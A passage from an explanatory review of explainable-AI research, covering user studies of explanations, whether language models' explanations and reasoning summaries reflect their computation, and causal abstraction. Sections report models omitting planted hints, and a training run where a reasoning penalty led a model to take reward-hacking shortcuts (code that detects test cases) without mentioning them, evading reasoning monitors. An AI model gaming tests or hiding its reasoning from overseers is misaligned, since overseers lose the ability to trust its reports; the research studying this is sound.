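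People predicted less well when the heat maps were 70% accurate than when they were 100% accurate, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so it doesn't show that 85% is good enough. Less accurate heat maps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out what the AI was doing, rather than making everyone's predictions a little worse. Even with perfect heat maps, only some participants did much better than chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what the AI had looked for.

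In an exploratory analysis, participants' ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only when the heat map was fully correct. With a less accurate heat map, people who felt they understood were no more likely to be right than those who didn't, so they couldn't rely on that feeling to notice a problem.

These percentages don't carry over to explanations in words. A heat map that overlaps 85% with the right part of a chart still highlights roughly the right area, but a refusal letter in which 15% of the statements are false could mislead the applicant completely.

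Baer and colleagues also review three earlier experiments in which people did worse after seeing plainly wrong explanations. In one, people identified birds with an AI's help, and incorrect or illogical explanations made their answers less accurate, especially among non-experts. In another, on architectural styles, people who had received incorrect explanations also did worse when they later worked alone. The third found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. All three measured task performance, so the explanations may have changed how much people relied on the AI rather than what they understood about it.

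### Is it worse to be wrong or to leave things out?

Kulesza and colleagues varied the soundness and completeness of the explanations separately in their experiment with a music recommender. The 17 participants were aged 19 to 34 and had no background in computer science. They listened to up to eight recommended songs with paper explanations in front of them, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the system had chosen it. Correct statements about the system raised a participant's score and incorrect ones lowered it, on a scale from 0 to 10.

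There were four groups of four or five people. One had explanations high in both soundness and completeness, and another had a medium level of both. The other two groups had explanations high in one and low in the other.

Completeness mattered more than soundness for understanding. Three of the four best scores came from the group with the most sound and most complete explanations, although the researchers had expected that much information to overwhelm people. Participants whose explanations were sound but incomplete had some of the worst scores. Across the four groups, the number of people who understood how the system picked artists rose with completeness and fell with soundness.

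The researchers think attention may explain why more truthful explanations did not help by themselves. For each song, these explanations showed several of the hundred decision trees the system used, and participants studied them closely. These participants looked at the one-page overview of the whole process 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for the group with the simplest explanations. They also expressed uncertainty or asked for more details more than twice as often as the other participants.

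People had less trust in explanations with very low soundness. The three lowest trust ratings all came from people who saw a tree with only one question. One of them complained that the explanation repeatedly mentioned loudness and left out everything else. The complaint was justified, because the real system used many features of each song.

But the participants could not tell what kind of fault they had found. They rated the accuracy and completeness of their explanations separately, but gave nearly the same rating for both, with an average difference of 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. Those given false but complete explanations even rated them slightly higher for accuracy than for completeness.

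The study was exploratory and far too small to settle the matter. The more complete explanations also contained extras, such as the one-page overview, which may have helped more than completeness itself. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that a short, strictly true explanation is the safe choice. Readers who get one true detail and no overall picture may fill in the rest themselves.

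### What readers add for themselves

All of Kulesza's participants assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though one of their sheets listed every feature it could use. One participant had read that sheet several times and still asked whether the computer had the lyrics.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied this habit with explanations that contained no errors. Their 200 participants lived in the United Kingdom, and 79% of them reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each person saw four explanations of a model that predicted the risk of a disease:

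- a bar chart of each input's overall importance,
- a chart of how the prediction would change with two of the inputs,
- a sentence describing a small change that would alter the prediction, and
- the model itself, either as a decision tree or as a formula with its weights.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For instance, the bar chart showed that glucose mattered most, but not whether a higher value of any input raised or lowered the risk, so the correct response to "increasing one's BMI and Insulin would increase the predicted risk" was "cannot infer".

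People did reasonably well on questions about what the explanations contained. They were right 85% of the time for the two-input chart, 68% for the bar chart, 53% for the sentence and 50% for the model itself. They did much worse at recognising what the explanations left open, scoring at best 39%, for the sentence. Xuan and colleagues' statistical analysis implies roughly 20% to 27% for the other three, below the 33% expected from random guessing. For the bar chart and the model itself, people who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than those who correctly declined to.

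Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations mislead people more when they are easier to understand, but their data only partly support this. The model itself was the hardest to understand, yet people were not significantly better at recognising its limits than those of the two charts. They did significantly better only with the sentence. Participants who understood more of what the explanations contained were not clearly better or worse at recognising what was missing.

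It is also unclear how much the explanations were to blame. Many people have heard that obesity raises the risk of diabetes, and would agree with the statement about BMI without looking at a chart. Xuan and colleagues had no group that judged the statements without an explanation, so they can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of prior beliefs. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem in a trial with house prices, where participants relied on their own ideas about inputs such as the crime rate instead of reading the explanation. For the main experiment, the researchers replaced the input names with codes from F1 to F5. The 46 participants in that experiment had technical backgrounds but still found SHAP's feature attributions harder to understand for borderline cases.

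Even a true statement about a single change can mislead. "With a debt of 20 instead of 30, you would have got the loan" is correct for the applicant in region 7, but someone who concludes from it that debt matters more than income would be wrong, because the lender's formula gives debt half the weight of income.

The *illusion of explanatory depth* is psychologists' term for people's belief that they understand something in far more depth than they do. In an experiment by Chromik and colleagues, cited by Xuan and colleagues, people overestimated what they had learned from feature attributions and treated explanations of single cases as descriptions of the whole model. An applicant who sees "region −10" among their scores might likewise assume that every applicant loses 10 points for their region.

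Shortening a text can make it seem more complete. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) describes user studies in which participants rated whether step-by-step reasoning had major gaps or missing steps. One study used the full reasoning that the language model DeepSeek R1 writes before it answers, and another used summaries of that reasoning. Participants in each study saw only one kind of text, so those who read the summaries could not see what had been dropped. The median rating was 3.33 for the full reasoning and 4.54 for the summaries, where a higher number means fewer gaps. Since a summary contains fewer steps than the original, participants must have been rating how smoothly the text read.

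### Explanations that change people's minds

Some truthful explanations persuade people without telling them anything useful. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) designed several AI agents based on well-known advice about what people like in an explanation. The agents promoted a route that was usually slower than the alternatives. Fifty people chose a route on maps that showed every route's travel time, read an agent's recommendation and chose again.

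One agent recommended a poor route and produced a long, truthful but irrelevant text about general matters such as traffic signals and road layout. Another compared its poor route only with slower ones. Each changed people's choices more than 43% of the time. The rate was 15% for an agent that discussed formulas and 18% for one that flattered the user's good taste. An agent that also recommended a poor route, but only listed the routes by speed, changed choices 10.7% of the time.

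Of the 50 participants, 44 changed their minds at least once. Afterwards, 78% of them chose to install one of the two most persuasive agents in their car. The travel times were visible throughout, so anyone could have seen that the advice was poor. But the participants had nothing to lose by taking a slower imaginary route, and some may have assumed that the agent knew something about the traffic. The plain agent differed from the others in both layout and wording, so the experiment can't show whether the layout or the wording protected people.

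In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) paid participants a bonus for every correct judgment, which might be expected to make them more careful. The participants were high school graduates who judged DeepSeek R1's answers to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough science to follow an explanation but rarely enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and each of the five groups had 25 people. The acceptance rates for wrong answers below are calculated from other figures in the paper.

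| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, full reasoning raised people's acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by 2, while a one-sided argument raised them by 14 and 5. The researchers conclude that both persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but the effect was much smaller for wrong answers. They also state that both increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. In their table, however, false trust was highest, at 47%, in the group that saw no explanation.

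Only the addition of arguments on both sides noticeably reduced acceptance of wrong answers, from 53% to 47%, but each group made only about 200 judgments, so differences of six or seven points could be chance. The finding that no group did well is more secure. The best groups were right 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

This experiment measured whether people can spot a wrong answer, not whether they can spot an explanation that misreports how the model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues describe an earlier study by Sharma and colleagues that comes closer to the second question. In that study, people who saw a language model's responses one at a time rated those with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

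### Why the results conflict

The studies' results differ most on trust. Changing the explanation changed it from 10% to 88% among the law students, but in the study of tweets, no explanation raised people's trust ratings. One reason is that the researchers measured trust differently, as willingness to deploy a model, answers to a questionnaire, the number of good decisions, or a switch from one route to another. Papenmeier and colleagues found that two such measures can give opposite results in the same experiment.

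Another reason is that participants differed in how much they could judge for themselves. Anyone can form an opinion on whether a tweet is offensive, so participants distrusted the model that was nearly always wrong, whatever it highlighted. The law students saw no predictions that they could check, so they had to rely on the explanation alone.

A false explanation can also make people less likely to follow an AI when they have opinions of their own. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to tell winning Eurovision songs from losing ones with an AI's help. Some received "bogus" explanations, written to be plausible but with little connection to what the AI had done. They were less likely to follow the AI than people who received no explanation, and participants in general tended to go with their own intuition. A plausible explanation gives people specific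 reasons to disagree with, which a verdict alone doesn't.

The effect may also differ between people. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when an AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of single decisions made people who dislike effortful thinking less likely to rely on it too much, but made people who enjoy effortful thinking more likely to. An average over both groups could show no effect.

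The findings on understanding conflict most obviously over how much to tell people. Kulesza's participants learned most from the longest and most accurate explanations, while Xuan's did poorly when they saw the whole model. Time probably explains much of the difference. Kulesza's sessions ran for up to two hours, with a researcher asking questions after every song, while Xuan's participants took an average of 13 minutes to get through four explanations and a questionnaire. Most people outside a laboratory are likely to be closer to Xuan's participants. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), an online study of decision support, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues were surprised to find that many participants spent little time on the explanations.

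Attention may also determine whether an explanation's content matters. Papenmeier and colleagues describe a 1978 psychology experiment in which people were more willing to grant a request if it came with any reason, even a nonsensical one. When granting it had greater consequences for them, a meaningful reason worked better than an empty one. A refused applicant has a lot at stake, so will presumably read the letter carefully.

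Careful reading may not be enough, though, because the people who noticed poor explanations had advantages that an applicant lacks. Kulesza's participants saw explanations of up to eight songs, which is how one of them noticed that loudness came up every time. The users who lost trust because of random highlighting had 15 tweets to look at and could see the model making mistakes. An applicant gets one letter about one decision and doesn't see anyone else's. They can check the facts in it, such as whether the lender has the right figure for their debt, but not whether the model used that figure. These experiments provide no evidence that they would notice if it hadn't.

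## Do language models' plain-language explanations report what was computed?

A language model that decides on loans can also write the refusal letter, and can simplify it or answer questions if the applicant finds it hard to follow. Somebody still has to put LIME's weights into words, whereas a language model's explanation takes almost no work to produce and almost anyone can read it. But the model writes the letter by the same process as everything else it writes. It has learned to continue text much as people would, and further training has steered it towards answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. Neither kind of training requires the letter to match the computation behind the refusal.

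### Reasons, reasoning and summaries

People use "the model's explanation" for three kinds of text. One is a *reason given afterwards*, which answers a question such as "Why did you refuse the loan?" The reason comes after the decision, so it can't have influenced it. The model can draw on internal states left over from making the decision, but it can also reread the loan application and write what a sensible lender would say.

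*Written reasoning*, which researchers call a chain of thought, comes before the answer. A language model produces text in small pieces, and each piece depends on the text so far, so a calculation written early can affect the answer. There is therefore more reason to count written reasoning as part of the computation than an explanation written after the answer. It is never the whole computation, because the network also does a great deal of unwritten work before producing each piece of text.

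The third text is a *summary of the reasoning*. Several companies keep the written reasoning to themselves and show users a shorter version.

Suppose a second lender uses a language model to decide on applications. The model's written reasoning might be mostly about the applicant's address and end in a refusal. The summary might read "Weighed income against existing commitments", and the letter might give the applicant's debt as the reason. All three would be fluent, and the applicant would normally see only the letter.

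### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, found a clear mismatch between a model's explanation and its computation in a very simple task. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They identified components inside the network that respond to particular features of the numbers, and followed how these components influence one another.

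The model used two paths at the same time. One estimated that the sum was somewhere in the low nineties. The other used only the last digits, and applied what was in effect a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near the low nineties that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. That method is correct and would help a child learn addition, but it isn't what the researchers found inside the network. The likely reason is that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its training texts contain many descriptions of carrying the 1, whereas the two-path method developed because it helped the model predict the right digits.

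Most comparisons of this kind are much harder, because nobody knows how a model arrived at a medical opinion or a view on a loan. (Even the account of the two paths simplifies the network, so its own faithfulness is in question.) Researchers have therefore looked for ways to detect an unfaithful explanation without examining the model's internals.

### Planting a hint

The best-known test of whether a model's explanation reports what was computed is to plant an influence on the answer and see whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They showed models several worked multiple-choice questions, with the options reordered so that the right answer was always (A), and then asked a new question. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 shifted towards (A), and accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 tasks. Their step-by-step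 explanations gave other reasons for choosing (A) and hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

The test doesn't require looking inside the network. If a model answers (C) without the pattern and (A) with it, the pattern changed the answer, and an explanation that doesn't mention it omits a decisive factor. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) concludes that such reasoning sometimes justifies an answer the model had already reached.

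Later models that write long reasoning before they answer did better, though not well. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic reported that when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The company then trained Claude to rely more on its reasoning in difficult mathematics and coding problems, hoping this would also make the reasoning more faithful. Faithfulness rose by a relative 63% on one test and 41% on another, but soon levelled off.

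It also matters whether one reads a model's reasoning or only its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases where a hint had swayed an openly available reasoning model. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 87.8% of them, and the visible answer in only 32.8%. In at least 55% of cases, then, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not. This is the more important number for laypeople, since most people read only the answer.

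In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) reports a bleaker result from 11 models and over 9,000 test cases. The models almost never mentioned hints unprompted, but when asked directly, they said they had noticed them. Telling the models they were being watched made no difference. When instructed to report hints, they did so more often, but they also reported hints that didn't exist, and their accuracy fell.

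The evidence doesn't establish Mehta's inference that models see the influential information and choose not to report it. The hint is still in the text when the model is asked the follow-up question, so the model can find it by rereading, even if it didn't affect the answer. The invented hints also weaken the inference, because a model that is told to find a hint tends to produce one.

These percentages depend heavily on how responses are scored. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran hint tests on several families of models, and two ways of scoring the same responses put faithfulness at 69.7% and 82.6%. That 13-point gap is larger than many of the differences between models that such studies report. Researchers have to decide, for example, whether a passing mention of a hint is enough or whether the text must acknowledge that the hint affected the answer.

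### Does the written reasoning do any work?

A model's written reasoning can mention everything relevant and still have no effect on the answer. One group of tests checks for this by altering the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cut it off early, inserted mistakes, reworded it, or replaced it with meaningless filler, as *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* describes. If the answer stays the same when filler replaces the reasoning, the model didn't need the content of the reasoning.

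*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied a similar idea to single reasoning steps in 16 models. A step is *necessary* if removing it changes the answer, and *sufficient* if the model can recover the answer from that step alone. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary, and the paper calls their reasoning decorative. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason by trial and error, 74% to 88% of steps were necessary on five of six tasks, and at most 2% were sufficient. On the sixth task, medical exam questions, only 24% were necessary.

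"Decorative" is a little harsh. One task was to decide whether a film review is positive, which a modern model can do without writing anything down, so the steps it writes may be unnecessary without being false. Like other removal tests, this one can also miss a step that matters if another step supports the same answer. Still, the low figures show that readers can't assume the answer followed from the steps above it. That assumption is safer for hard calculations, where the model needs to write down its intermediate results.

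### Does an explanation help predict the next answer?

Hint tests are also limited because newer models fall for planted hints less often, which leaves fewer cases in which to check whether they mention one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore tests whether a model's explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases, as it should if it truly reveals how the model decides.

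The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same dataset, one that differs in at most two features, such as the patient's age and type of chest pain.
3. A second language model, the predictor, guesses how the first will answer the similar case. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
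4. The first model answers the similar case, which shows whether each guess was right.

The resulting measure is the *normalized simulatability gain*:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%, meaning that the explanations removed 30% of its mistakes. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made the predictor less accurate.

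The researchers tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Five language models served as predictors. Explanations helped for every model tested, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or a net 4 to 11 more correct predictions per 100 similar cases. The average gain ranged from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

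The researchers classed about 5% to 15% of each model's explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the similar case wrong after reading the explanation. The smallest model had the highest rate, at 15.1%, while the largest commercial models were mostly between 6% and 8%. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, and explained that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

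Unlike that example, the wider pattern doesn't suggest a model hiding a bias. On the income data, misleading explanations were no more likely than usual when race, sex or age changed, but they were more likely when education and occupation changed. The researchers think most failures occur because it is difficult to describe how the most relevant factors combine. Some come from inconsistency. One of the models, Qwen3-32B, varied so much in its answers to the same question that even a perfect predictor could have achieved a gain of only 77.8%. Its measured gain was 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

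Any sensible explanation might have helped the predictors, whichever model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, shows how much of the gain remained.

| Family being explained | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from an outsider's | Share that remained |
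|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations from another model that knew only the case and the answer provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Much of what makes these explanations predictive may therefore be general knowledge about why anyone would give that answer, which different models share because they learned from similar texts.

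### What prediction leaves open

A good score on this test shows that the explanation conveys something true about which answers the model will give. That is often enough for an applicant who wants to know what to change. But like Lakkaraju and Bastani's perfect fidelity score, the score doesn't establish that the model followed the process described.

The test doesn't work for the addition example. Anyone who knows arithmetic can predict that the model will answer 95, with or without an explanation, and if accuracy without explanations is already 100%, the formula divides zero by zero. A test based on answers also can't distinguish between two methods of addition that always give the same sum.

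Failure is more informative than success, at least in a single case. GPT-5.2's principle of not intervening implied an answer that the model then didn't give, so the principle can't have been the whole reason. (An answer that varied at random could produce the same result, which is why repeated trials matter.)

The gains are also averages over benign questions. The researchers note that a model with an incentive to misreport its reasons might behave differently, and that an average offers little assurance where a single failure would be serious. The predictors were language models, and the experiment didn't test whether people could learn as much from the same explanations. In earlier studies, lay readers often drew conclusions that an explanation didn't support.

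### When a penalty reached the reasoning

Google discovered by accident that training can give a model an incentive to misreport its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or *reward hack*, earns a high score without doing the task, for example with code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results.

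Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

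Anyone who monitored the run by reading the reasoning would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen by a quarter. If the 26% reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, there were 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start. The number the model did not mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Cheating-related words declined much more than that, so the model may also have written less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

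A calculation shows why a penalty can have this effect. Suppose a grader gives 1 point to a solution that passes the tests and deducts half a point whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time, and a shortcut always passes.

| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 1.0 | 0.5 |
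| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Without the penalty, leaving the shortcut out of the reasoning earns no extra reward. With the penalty, leaving it out earns half a point more. A harsher penalty would only widen this difference, because it doesn't change the reward in the third row. The model can learn to omit the shortcut without any intent to deceive, because training strengthens whatever earned more reward, and here that includes reasoning that happens not to mention the shortcut.

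The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over. But in a similar Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Dragan and Popa use the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI has a similar policy and says it aims to avoid strong optimization pressure on written reasoning.

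The same logic applies to explanations written for the public. A reward that depends only on how an explanation reads will improve plausibility, but will improve faithfulness only by luck. Suppose a lender trains its model on customers' ratings of refusal letters, and customers find "your debt was too high" more acceptable than "you live in region 7". The model will learn to cite debt more often, while the address affects its decisions as much as before. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* proposes instead rewarding explanations for how much they improve predictions of the model's behavior, so that the reward at least depends on something the model does.

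Companies usually train a model's final answer, including the explanation that follows, on people's preferences. This may be one cause of the large difference between reasoning and answers in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*.

Leaving the written reasoning alone preserves only what the model writes down, and models could come to write down a smaller share of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a news report that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, which lets it do some reasoning outside the written sequence. The written reasoning could then be entirely honest but cover less of the computation.

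### The summary that users see

Users of the best-known commercial models don't usually see the raw reasoning. Anthropic tells developers that the "thinking" text they receive is always a summary. According to an earlier version of its documentation, a different model writes the summary, which preserves the key ideas. By contrast, *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed users the raw reasoning as of March 2026.

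Very little published evidence shows how accurate the summaries are. OpenAI reported a score of 0.95 for the summarizer of its o3 and o4-mini models, but that test measured whether the summaries contained unsafe material, not whether they matched the reasoning.

The most direct comparison comes from a security paper, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), which recovered hidden reasoning from commercial models and compared some of it with the official summaries. The hidden text was about five times as long as the summaries. In nine cases where the model had written down an answer before working out a justification, eight of the summaries gave some sign of this, and the ninth contained only remarks about formatting. That is a fairly good result for the summaries, but nine cases are far too few for a reliable error rate.

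The same paper shows how different a final answer can look from the hidden reasoning before it. Claude Opus 4.8 was asked how often a professor gets wet if the professor keeps umbrellas at home and at the office and takes one only when it rains. In its hidden reasoning, the model began by recognising a classic problem and stating a formula from memory that was missing a factor, and only then set out to check it. The visible answer began by defining the possible states of the system, as a textbook would. A student who read it would think the model had derived the result from first principles.

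Models often provide no summary of their reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights under three sets of instructions, and the summaries were empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases, although the models produced some 1,700 to 3,500 tokens (word fragments) of hidden reasoning per case. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026), the summary was missing for 138 responses at low effort and 101 at high effort. The researchers scored every missing summary as showing no sign of caution or checking, but noted that the model might have done both in its hidden reasoning.

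A smooth summary of a model's reasoning might mislead readers in a way that an empty one doesn't, since people who read summaries of DeepSeek R1's reasoning noticed fewer gaps than people who read the original. Even an accurate summary can miss what swayed the answer, because the summarizing model works from the written reasoning and can't restore an influence left out of it.

### Explaining somebody else's numbers

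Language models also explain other systems. The usual method is to compute feature attributions for a conventional model and have a language model turn them into a short narrative. Meske and colleagues see this as a way to give nurses reasons instead of scores. The narrative can be checked against the attributions, which makes the language model's errors easier to find.

For the refused applicant in region 7, a careful explanation based on the attribution scores would be that income counted in the applicant's favour, and debt and region counted against. A more satisfying explanation might add that the lender is more cautious in region 7 because the region has seen many defaults. That could well be true, but the scores give only the size of each effect, not the reason for it, which is what readers want and what a fluent writer will supply.

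A second language model could test part of this by trying to recover the scores from the story, much as Mayrhuber and colleagues had one copy of a model rebuild a formula from another copy's description. The test would reveal a missing factor or a reversed sign. It would not reveal the invented defaults, because the second model could still recover the scores with them in the story, so someone would also have to check each statement against the source. The story also inherits any fault in the attribution, including the kind that led the Shapley method to list the wrong two reasons in a refusal notice.

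One method in Sun's thesis links the two kinds of explanation more closely by using highlighted parts of the input to guide the written one. The aim is to keep the prose tied to what influenced the model. This limits what the writer can add from general knowledge, but the written explanation can be no more faithful than the highlighting.

Language models also tend to leave out qualifications. For *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Many summaries turned a limited finding into a general one, for example by changing "the treatment was effective in this group of patients" to "the treatment is effective". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones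 to overgeneralize, and asking the models to be accurate did not solve the problem.

When explaining a decision, dropping a qualification is worse than leaving out a detail, because it can make the explanation false. "Everyone who scores 30 gets a loan, except in region 7" is true. Without "except in region 7", it becomes explanation (B), which is false for the applicant reading it. Qualifications are an obvious thing to cut from a text that has to be short and easy, because they add length and make sentences less fluent.

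The models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested are now old, but people still seem to have an advantage. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), judges compared human summaries with those of five language models and preferred the human version for faithfulness to the source 68% of the time on average. When the models had to list the document's three to five most important claims, with evidence for each, before summarizing, the human version still won 65% of the time.

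## Can a higher-level summary be faithful to the computation beneath it?

Shortening an explanation doesn't always make it less accurate. "The lender compares a score with a regional threshold" leaves out income, debt and missed payments, but it is true of every applicant. Similarly, a programmer looking for a bug reasons about the program's variables and ignores the voltages in the chip, and few people would say this distorts what the computer does. If large networks also have accurate descriptions that leave out low-level detail, laypeople could get explanations that are both simple and faithful.

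### When a summary is exact

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) worked out when a coarse description of a system is a correct account of its causes and effects. They saw a use for this in explainable AI, where a complete causal model often exists but is too complicated for people to understand. The theory is now called *causal abstraction*, and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied it to neural networks.

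The theory compares a detailed model, L, with a summary, H. Both must specify what would happen under an *intervention*, which sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it. Two maps connect the models. The first, τ, converts a state of L into a state of H. The second, ω, converts an intervention on L into the corresponding intervention on H. In the notation of Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, H is an exact account of L if

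τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. On the left, someone intervenes in the detailed model, runs it and summarises the result. On the right, they translate the intervention into the summary's terms and run the summary. Both routes must give the same answer.

In the lender's case, L contains the applicant's income, debt, missed payments and region, along with the decision. H replaces the first three with the score. Suppose an applicant in region 6 earns 40, owes 30 and has missed no payments, so the score is 40 − 15 = 25 and the lender refuses the application. Raising income by 10 and cutting debt by 20 are different interventions on L, but both bring the score to 35, so they are the same intervention on H. H can give only one decision for a score of 35 in a given region, so it can be exact only if both changes have the same effect on the real decision, which they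 do.

The table compares two versions of H. One compares the score with 30, and the other compares it with the region's threshold.

| Change to the applicant | Score | Lender's decision | "Compare with 30" | "Compare with the region's threshold" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Income up by 10 | 35 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Debt down by 20 | 35 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
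| Income up by 10, move to region 7 | 35 | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| Debt down by 20, move to region 7 | 35 | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |

The first version is accurate until the applicant moves to region 7. The second is always accurate, because income, debt and missed payments affect the decision only through the score, and the region affects it only through the threshold.

This condition is stricter than perfect fidelity. The explanation based on the Riverside branch had perfect fidelity but doesn't meet it, because moving an account doesn't change the decision.

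*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proves that three operations are enough to turn detailed variables into coarse ones: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of one variable. The lender's summary uses all three. It ignores intermediate steps such as halving the debt, merges three inputs into a score, and treats all regions with a threshold of 30 as the same. Each operation can go wrong, and the summary fails if it treats region 7 like the others.

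This is consistent with the theorems about unavoidable error, because H and τ together compute the same decisions as L and so can't have a lower Kolmogorov complexity than the function L computes. They leave out how L arrives at its decisions, which can be nearly all of the detail in a large network.

### Swapping states inside a network

The table tests only decisions, so a network that imitated the lender perfectly would pass regardless of how it worked inside. Geiger and colleagues point out that any behaviour fits a causal model with only two variables, an input and an output, and they treat LIME's fidelity as an approximate version of that match. Researchers have to intervene on a network's internal states to learn whether it computes anything like a score before reaching a decision.

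They usually do this with an *interchange intervention*, which swaps a state between two runs:

1. Run the network on applicant A, who lives in region 6 and scores 25, and on applicant B, who scores 45.
2. Run it on A again, but replace the state that supposedly holds the score with the same state from B's run.
3. See whether the decision changes from refusal to approval, as it should if that state holds the score.

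Geiger and colleagues demonstrate the method on a puzzle with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. The researchers set a network's weights by hand so that four of its 24 intermediate units dealt with the first pair and another four with the second.

For the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, only the first pair matches, so the answer is no. For square, triangle, triangle, triangle, the second pair matches. Copying the state for the second pair from this run into the first run should therefore change the first run's answer to yes, and it does. Three shapes give 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations for swapping one result and 531,441 for swapping both. The algorithm predicted the network's answer in every case.

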